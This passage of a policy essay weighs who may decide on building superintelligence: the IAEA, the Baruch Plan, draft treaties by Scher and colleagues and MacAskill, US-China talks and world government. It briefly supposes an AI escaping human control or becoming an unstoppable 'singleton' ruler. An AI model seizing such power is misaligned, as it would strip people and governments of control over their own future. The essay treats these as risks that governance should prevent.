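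The IAEA's record gives this argument some support. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. He was right on both points, but the United States and Britain invaded thirteen days later.

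Governments would have done better to trust the agency on the facts. But ElBaradei was not claiming a right to decide whether to go to war, and finding a weapons programme would not have settled whether an invasion was justified. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people should be in charge because they know better.

Suppose every specialist agreed that a certain system had a 2% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most cancers. Someone with months to live might accept those odds while someone with young children might not, and neither would be mistaken about the technology. They would disagree about what is worth risking, and about whether anyone may impose the risk on people who would refuse it. Specialists have no special knowledge of either question.

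Specialists' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI range from far below 1% to near certainty. The agency's officials would have to choose which specialists to believe, and many of the best informed work for AI companies.

Defenders of expertise can suggest that governments or voters decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists judge whether a system exceeds it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, but its specialists have an easier job because governments have already ruled out new bombs and inspectors can weigh uranium. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that a system more capable than people will escape human control. If the evidence were unclear, whoever certified the system as safe enough would in effect be accepting the risk for everyone.

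The IAEA's practice in Iran is a better model. When its inspectors cannot tell whether Iran is complying, they report that, and governments have to decide what to do. An AI agency that did the same would protect people only if the underlying rule stopped developers from going ahead while the question was open.

### An inspecting agency and the four tests

No existing agency has a mandate to inspect AI. The IAEA's Statute covers atomic energy, so governments would have to amend it heavily or write a new treaty. Under the Call's terms, a new institution could inform a decision but not make one. An agency with the power to forbid or license superintelligence would need much more authority, even if its founders named it after the IAEA.

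Representativeness matters more for the board that judges inspectors' reports than for the inspectors, who are supposed to report the same facts whoever sent them. The IAEA's Board gives the countries most advanced in nuclear technology regular seats but no veto, and Russia and China lost the vote on Iran heavily. An AI board on this pattern would seat the United States and China and could outvote them. Governments agreed in 1999 to enlarge the IAEA's Board to 43 members, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect, so a new agency should probably make its board representative from the start.

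An inspecting agency cannot make anyone comply. It depends on governments to admit its staff and on the Security Council, with its vetoes, to act on its reports. It would be most useful if the United States and China had already agreed to stop and each mainly feared that the other would cheat. Inspectors can help a government that wants others to believe it. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later opened its records, and the IAEA confirmed that the programme was over.

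The agency's staff answer to the Director General, who answers to the Board. A state that disputes the meaning of the Statute can take the matter to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII. Staff may not take instructions from governments or disclose industrial secrets, and AI companies would insist on similar terms. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the inspectors' work. The November report on Iran was confidential, and the public learned its contents from a leak.

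## Proposed bodies that would hold the decision themselves

Inspectors only check compliance with rules that governments have made. States could go further and delegate the decision itself by creating a body with the power to forbid dangerous work, license it, or do it in its own laboratories. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946. Several researchers have since drafted equivalents for AI, but no government has adopted one.

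### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said it should own or manage every atomic activity that might endanger world security, and inspect and license the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. National laboratories could still do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers.

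Baruch thought a monopoly would make cheating easier to spot, because any plant not run by the Authority would be a violation in itself and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic science, because inspectors who knew less than the governments they watched might miss a new route to a bomb.

Baruch wanted swift punishment for offences such as running a dangerous project without a licence, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. He thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. His demand to remove the veto reversed American policy. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that American officials had insisted on the veto when governments wrote the UN Charter because they would not let others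 order American troops into action. The officials and scientists who had drafted the original plan unanimously opposed Baruch's punishments, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable. Delegates who applauded the speech in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. Baruch had offered to dispose of American bombs only after international controls were working, so each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in those years, so without a veto the Soviet Union's opponents could have voted to punish it, possibly by war.

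A better voting rule would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not either. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but he wanted them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let a control body take some decisions by majority vote, and Wu suggests that the Americans missed a chance to find out which decisions.

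In December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### A ban run by two governments

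Scher and colleagues avoid Baruch's difficulty by giving a veto to each of the two countries with the leading laboratories. Under Article I of their draft treaty, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, let anyone in its territory do so, or permit work that materially advances toward it. Parties must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop states outside the treaty from doing these things.

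The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met this definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. In practice, the computing limits would determine what is banned.

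The treaty would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections. It would also appoint, and could recall, a Director-General to run the Technical Body, which would track chips and oversee training. Other parties could join the Council's debates at its invitation but could not vote.

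Every positive decision of the Council needs consensus, and each member can veto what the Technical Body decides. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in writing and on the spot, any training run between the thresholds of 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore generally need permission from the United States and China, even if Brazil's government approved.

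The Director-General could tighten the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council confirmed it. Either the United States or China could end an emergency measure by withholding confirmation. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those that now take nine times as much computation. The treaty would ban the research behind this trend, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress anyway, so the limits would gradually weaken if the Council were deadlocked.

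Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other parties may suggest changes, which the Council may ignore. Scher and colleagues comment that amendments need substantial support from the parties, but their text requires only the Council's agreement. This delegates far more power than the ozone treaty does by letting a majority adjust limits. A government that ratified the AI treaty might later be bound by articles it had never seen.

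The treaty has no end date, so the amendment rule also determines who could lift the ban. The United States and China could lift it together over the objections of every other party, and either could keep it in force indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the treaty, including a years-long record of success in alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to build the first superintelligence. These conditions are advice to world leaders and are not part of the treaty.

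A state could leave, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

If a party has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is building superintelligence or about to start, Article XII allows it to sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The party must first try milder measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. It must explain its action publicly, keep it proportionate and take no territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

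Baruch wanted governments to punish violators together, with no veto, whereas Scher and colleagues keep the veto but let each government act alone. Under their proposal, the United States could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, but China could still strike an American data centre based on its own reading of the evidence. The United States would have promised in advance not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. The Senate would surely object to that. Scher and colleagues answer that frightened governments would act anyway, that a clear threat deters cheating, and that written limits make abuse less likely.

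### Projects that would build advanced AI

Other designs would let the new body build the technology itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. This resembles the monopoly on explosives research that Baruch proposed. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the consortium.

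A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), presents the consortium as democratic oversight, in which work could go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. Many of those leaders would be unelected, and the process needs a rule for when leaders and experts disagree.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded to own a global system of communications satellites, is a better precedent than the wartime atomic bomb project. They reason that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably have mainly commercial uses. Under Intelsat's interim terms of 1964, the United States had about 61% of the votes. Permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote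 at 40%.

MacAskill developed the idea into a plain-English treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside it. That limit is a thousand times higher than the cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty, because MacAskill's treaty is meant to control who builds AGI, not to stop its development.

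Countries would vote according to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that had kept below the limit and had not attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

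Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to build into it, would need two thirds of the vote. The main text also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. If only the founders had voting shares at the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could make major decisions alone under the appendix's rule. Under the main text, it would need the agreement of at least five other founders.

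MacAskill adds other safeguards to the voting rules. The project would put half of its data centres outside the United States and fit all of them with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If technically feasible, it would also split the encrypted model among the founders so that no one could run it without the agreement of two thirds of them. These safeguards matter because the voting terms are meant to be temporary, and governments would negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Other countries could bargain down the American share of Intelsat because the United States still needed them as partners and customers, but a government that already controlled AGI might not need other countries at all.

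### Whether a coalition may bind states that stay out

Scher and colleagues would allow parties to their treaty to use force against a state that stayed out, even though the treaty could not legally bind it. They argue that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, and that no government has a right to impose that risk on people who have not accepted it. In their view, people at risk may defend themselves by force if nothing milder will work and the force is proportionate, so a coalition formed to prevent the danger may stop a state that never agreed to its rules.

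Most people accept something like this in ordinary life. If a man is building a bomb in his flat, his neighbours may stop him even if he never signed the tenants' agreement. On Christiano's account of legitimacy, states may likewise pressure, and perhaps coerce, a government that unreasonably refuses to help avert a catastrophe.

The claim that everyone is in danger fits a nearly finished superintelligence much better than the activities the draft treaty would forbid. A state outside the treaty that used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a translation model would fall under the treaty's presumption, and only parties to the treaty could own large clusters of chips. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a good reason for governments to accept low limits on themselves, but a weaker reason to bomb somebody else's data centre, because the attacker would be causing certain deaths to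 prevent a catastrophe of unknown probability.

A government outside the coalition could accept that nobody may impose such a risk and still ask whether the coalition's members follow that principle. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded their cap by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them. A coalition that builds AGI is in a much worse position, because it imposes on outsiders the risk that it forbids them to create. The same argument would then entitle outsiders to attack the coalition. MacAskill lists strikes on data centres, and even war, among the threats that other countries might make if the United States built AGI alone.

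The claim that people may defend themselves by force is easier to justify morally than legally. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Wu reports that Baruch's delegation faced the same problem and suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include preparatory steps. Scher and colleagues similarly declare that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The parties to a treaty can agree on such a reading among themselves, but they cannot take away an outsider's right under the Charter not to be attacked. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence against a future bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

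Scher and colleagues cite cases in which governments have acted against weapons programmes, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. They acknowledge that precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they will work. After the strikes on Iran, the IAEA lost track of the country's uranium. The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorising it, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution. Without authorisation, a government might still be morally right to break the law if it really were preventing human extinction. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, so the coalition would probably use force only against weaker countries.

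The hardest question is who judges whether the danger is real. Under Article XII, the attacking government makes that judgement, and the Council reviews it only after the attack. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could block an unfavourable finding, because the Council decides by consensus. Both countries would also benefit from stopping a rival, which gives them a reason to judge its laboratories dangerous. Governments can badly misjudge evidence of a threat, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq's weapons in 2003. Requiring independent experts to confirm the evidence before an attack would help, but any government could avoid the requirement by declaring an emergency.

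Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that a coalition may stop an outsider that is about to build superintelligence. Rightly stopping the outsider would not give the coalition the right to decide how many chips the outsider may own or when anyone may build superintelligence, just as taking a drunk driver's keys does not give a passer-by the right to set speed limits. The coalition would need another source of authority for those decisions, such as the consent of the people it governed.

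### What people without a seat would get

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, and the nine founders of MacAskill's project have about 9%. Everyone else would depend on what the members chose to give them.

Scher and colleagues' treaty mostly offers protection. If it worked, people in countries outside the Council would be as safe from superintelligence as Americans. They could keep using existing AI, and their governments could attend a review conference every three years, raise disputes and suggest amendments. People in states outside the treaty would get the same protection but would have no vote, no place at the conference and no large chip clusters. They might also die in an attack, since the attacker must limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and the treaty gives them no right to compensation. Unusually,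 the treaty would let anyone who reports a secret project in good faith claim protection from retaliation, and parties would have to offer asylum to the whistleblower and their family.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose distributing the benefits of advanced AI equitably among the states that sign. People whose governments refused to sign would bear the risk of the consortium's work with no promised share of the gains.

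MacAskill's plan is more generous to outsiders. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population. They could also buy access to some models and would receive a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. If every country outside the nine founders qualified, Nigeria, with about 237 million people, would own roughly 0.2% of the project. The United States would own 52%, though unlike Nigeria it would have paid for its shares. The project would decide who was in good standing, and its members could withdraw the benefits by a two-thirds vote. People whose rulers broke the limit would lose access to AI-related trade even if they had opposed the decision.

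In the Forethought note, MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, since he thinks the most likely alternative is domination by the United States alone. That gives other governments a reason to prefer the project to that alternative, but it does not mean their people would have authorised the result.

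### Delegation and the four tests

These bodies would have as clear a mandate as any treaty conference could, because states would have delegated this specific decision to them. But states' consent would be weak in Scher and colleagues' design, because two governments could rewrite the treaty after the others had ratified it.

The people who proposed these bodies deliberately made them unrepresentative so that they would work. Scher and colleagues limit the number of governments whose agreement the treaty needs so that it can be changed quickly. MacAskill gives the United States a majority so that it will join. A Council of the United States and China could halt most of the world's advanced AI work, which gives it a strong claim to authority on Raz's account. MacAskill's project would probably have to go without China, since he thinks the United States would not accept China as a founder,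 and he admits that China's absence could lead to a race or a war.

Accountability in these proposals is mostly internal. The Director-General of Scher and colleagues' Technical Body answers to the Council, but no court or vote of the other parties can overrule the Council. The treaty's review conferences can assess how it is working, but the text gives them no power to change it. The founders in MacAskill's proposal would have a stronger check on one another, since they could withhold their parts of the model or shut down a data centre. But half of the computers would be in the United States, so the American government might be able to disable the shutdown switches there before anyone else could use them.

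## Whether the states able to enforce a decision could make it for the rest

Both MacAskill's project and Scher and colleagues' treaty give the most power to the governments they would fail without. Some people conclude more broadly that whoever can enforce a decision on superintelligence has the right to make it. The idea is old. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

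### The argument from enforcement

The argument, applied to superintelligence, has three premises. First, a decision that nobody can enforce does not settle the matter, because the laboratories will continue their work. Second, nobody can have the right to settle a matter that they are unable to settle. Third, only the United States and China, acting together, could enforce a decision. So if anyone has the right to decide, those two governments do.

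Governments obey many decisions that nobody could force on them. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Bakassi, a peninsula thought to be rich in oil, to Cameroon. Nigeria held it and had a much stronger army, and the Court has no police. Nigeria objected, negotiated, and withdrew its troops in 2006. But Nigeria had no reason to fear that Cameroon would use Bakassi to overpower it. A government that closed its laboratories would fear being overpowered by a rival that kept its own open, so a decision on superintelligence needs enforcement, or at least reliable inspection, more than most decisions.

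A body can have the right to make a decision without having the force to carry it out, because deciding and enforcing are separate jobs that different people often do. In 1957 Arkansas defied federal courts that had ordered a school in Little Rock to admit black pupils. The courts had no soldiers, so President Eisenhower sent the army, and he told Americans that personal opinions of the ruling had no bearing on enforcing it. The United States and China could likewise enforce a decision made by a conference of treaty parties. They have not agreed to do so, but refusing to obey anybody else does not in itself give a government the right to decide.

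The United States and China also probably could not enforce a decision by themselves, and other states could probably help. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all have companies that the makers of advanced chips depend on. More seriously, neither the United States nor China could force the other to stop without risking a nuclear war. A halt would last only while both preferred it to a race. It would therefore depend on an agreement without enforcement, which is worthless according to the argument.

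Their power over other countries is more real. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies based in the United States were exempt. The rule may change what companies in Jakarta can build, but it gives the American government no right to decide Indonesia's policy on AI. If control over chips did confer that right, countries would gain or lose it as the chip industry moved.

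Even with all three premises granted, the argument shows only that if anyone has the right to decide, the United States and China do. It does not show that anyone has that right, because power may be necessary for authority without being enough. A kidnapper has the power to decide whether a hostage lives, but no right to do so. Still, no halt can work without these two governments, which gives them a responsibility to act that Tuvalu does not have.

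### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments already have a forum in which they could negotiate a halt, but so far they have used it for much less. Just before Xi's state visit in September 2026, their trade negotiators agreed to set up an AI dialogue under the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. They also held its first session, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

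The presidents then endorsed the dialogue, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists seventh. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but nothing on the list limits what either country may build.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts together the two governments' texts on the dialogue, which are nearly identical apart from its name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Since Washington now uses the term for all AI,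 the American title does not show that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

Trump and Xi also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. By November, Bessent was a little more specific, and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

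When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. The new American chip rule took effect the same day.

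The main result on AI was the unwritten understanding about military decisions. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes further, but how much further is unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers once to "any military decisions" and elsewhere only to major operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the dialogue's promised November session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

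### What an agreement between the two could bind

Suppose that Trump and Xi went much further and agreed that neither country would allow superintelligence. A treaty would need the Senate's approval. Trump could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but his successor could drop it. In Shenzhen he told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Trump has two years left in office.

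An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other states. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks, and invited other states to join. More than 100 did, but France and China refused and kept testing there, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and China could put more pressure on outsiders today by withholding chips, but a country denied chips would still have no duty to comply.

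The governments of about four fifths of humanity would have had no part in the decision. Many of them care about AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier. A real halt would serve their people's most basic interest, staying alive, but the terms could still be bad for them. A limit on training might stop a company in Toronto or Paris from catching up while American and Chinese companies went on selling the powerful models they already had. If the American and Chinese governments chose a weak limit, a country that wanted a stricter one could do nothing about it.

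The setting of the talks makes this worse, because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry counted the understanding on AI among their results. Negotiators who can trade soybeans, tariffs and chip licences for one another may trade safety rules too, and nobody in the room would represent the other countries that would share the danger. Bessent says the United States wants to reduce shared risks, but also that American laboratories must keep their lead.

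### Paris, the G20 and Shanghai

Other governments have tried to organise without waiting for the two. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought nine governments and nine companies together by video to sign a declaration, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The nine countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, which together have about 4% of the world's population. The American government did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

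The signatories agreed to work towards a common way of evaluating the most advanced models, to publish non-sensitive results, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The text does not mention superintelligence or specify who could order a shutdown.

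*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). The companies' participation partly makes up for this, because they control systems that most of the governments at the meeting cannot regulate. But a company can break such a promise without violating a treaty, and it has no standing to accept a risk on the public's behalf. The companies also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", which for most of what OpenAI builds means the US government.

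Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use it to put AI at the forefront of the discussions and advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and the African Union, so its members have well over half of the world's population. But it works by consensus, and no treaty fixes who belongs. In November 2025 Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to the Miami summit.

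The G20's record on tax suggests that it could spread a rule on AI quickly without a treaty, but probably couldn't hold its strongest member to it. In October 2021 its leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, which more than 130 countries had accepted, and dozens of governments then changed their laws to apply it. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of its main rules.

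China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that 29 countries, mostly poorer ones, signed up, and that the group focuses on development and technology transfer. Mills mentions no power to forbid or license anything. The organization's appeal is easy to understand, since a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, nearly all in the global South, belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives. But its 29 members are only 15% of the UN's membership. They could not restrain American laboratories, and they could restrain Chinese ones only if Beijing let them.

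### What the nuclear bargain gave in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for a rule that favours a few states and nearly all the others accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union, enemies in most other matters, presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments bargained over the text for most of a year. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

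The countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got several things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them help with it. The nuclear powers also accepted a duty to negotiate disarmament, which the two original drafts had left out of the binding articles. They agreed that the treaty could be reviewed every five years and would last for 25 years instead of indefinitely. For many governments, the most valuable gain was probably that their neighbours gave up the bomb too.

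States without nuclear weapons could bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Washington and Moscow needed them to sign it. West Germany, Japan and Sweden all had the skills to build a bomb and would have been hard to stop without their agreement. Most countries today have no comparable leverage over the United States and China on AI, since few could build superintelligence soon. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have more leverage because the chip industry needs their companies.

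The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept only part of their side of the bargain. They have cut the world's warheads from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of them has disarmed. In 1995 the other parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promised ban on nuclear tests, and so gave up the leverage of an expiry date. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty to outlaw nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Yet North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so most governments evidently think an unfair rule is better for them than no rule.

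An American and Chinese ban that applied equally to both countries would be fairer than the nuclear treaty, since no country has a superintelligence to keep. If the two reserved the right to build one, the bargain would be much worse for other countries, which would be relying on a promise to share the benefits from governments that might soon be too powerful for anyone to hold them to it.

### Joining late

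Defenders of a narrow agreement can reply that two governments might start it because nobody else can, and that it could gain legitimacy later if other governments were free to join and contest its terms.

Antarctica is a rough precedent for a few states deciding for the rest. In 1959 twelve states signed a treaty that in effect put them in charge of the continent. Any UN member could join, but newcomers got a vote only if they did substantial research there. From the early 1980s Malaysia attacked the arrangement at the UN as a rich countries' club, and the members soon gave votes to India, Brazil and China. In 1991 they banned mining, abandoning a convention to regulate it that they had finished three years earlier. Australia, France and environmental campaigners had more to do with the ban than Malaysia did. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011.

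The Antarctic case partly supports the reply, since outsiders did gain votes and the members did change an important rule. But a poor country still has to pay for polar research before it can vote, and Malaysia spent almost thirty years outside the treaty. The wait did Malaysia little harm because nobody was mining Antarctica during that time. People left out of a decision on superintelligence might not have that long to gain a vote.

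A right to join also means little without a vote. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, for example, parties without a seat on the Executive Council could complain but not change anything. It would be better if the United States and China included in the original text a date when other parties would receive votes, and a court or panel that could hear complaints against either of them. They would have less reason to grant these later, once other countries had closed their own laboratories and had nothing left to bargain with.

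## World government: the power to enforce, and who could create it

An agreement between the United States and China would leave everyone else relying on two governments to keep it. A world government could pass one law on superintelligence for everyone and enforce it in California and Beijing as well as in Kenya. It would have worldwide the sovereignty that each state now claims at home, meaning the supreme authority to make law for a territory and compel people there to obey. No world government has ever existed, and its advocates often mean different things by the term.

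### Four forms

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Wendt (2003) follows Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. For a world state to exist, countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for binding decisions about force. Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, rely on their armies, and do without a single leader. Wendt thinks something like a "completed" European Union covering the whole planet would qualify.

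A federation with limited powers would have the final say on a few subjects and leave the rest to its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing sovereignty in this way. In principle, the founders could limit the federation to superintelligence. But to close a laboratory that the American government wanted to keep open, it would still need either an army stronger than the American one or American courts and police willing to carry out its orders. Albert Einstein considered the same problem in 1946 because of the atomic bomb, and concluded that a world government must have sole control of offensive weapons.

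A world parliament within the UN would represent people directly, alongside the General Assembly, which represents governments. It might make law or only give advice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton", which is much broader than "world government". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody had the power to stop. Letting a company build superintelligence might therefore create a world ruler that nobody had voted for.

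### The case for a world government

In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published a plan for the UN to keep the peace by law. States would give up their right to amass weapons and wage war, and submit their disputes to institutions that could judge them and enforce the rulings. A country that disarms alone is vulnerable to its neighbours, much as one that closes its AI laboratories alone may fall behind a rival. But the plan needed the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders regarded Western proposals for world government as attempts to impose American capitalism.

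Wendt argues that states will end up in a world state whether or not they plan to. Because no state can count on others for protection, each has a reason to develop better weapons, and war becomes more destructive. The growing destruction pushes states to stop conquering one another, then to give up war, and then to defend one another against aggressors. That arrangement is still unstable, because any state can change its mind and rearm. Wendt holds that people and states also want others to recognise them as equals, and that nobody can rely on this recognition until a common power enforces it. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years.

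Wendt cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and fewer than 200 at the time he wrote. But UN membership has risen from 51 to 193 since 1945, mostly because empires broke up. Wendt admits that nuclear weapons may slow the move toward a world state, since governments that can deter one another may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty. He expects the great powers to accept one as weaker states and terrorist groups acquire more destructive weapons. Superintelligence could have the opposite effect by giving one or two countries such an advantage that they had little to fear from anyone. Even if a world state were inevitable, that would not give it the right to rule.

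Bostrom made a more cautious argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass and a battery, for example, few cities would survive for long. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of such dangers, and that the strength of this reason for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

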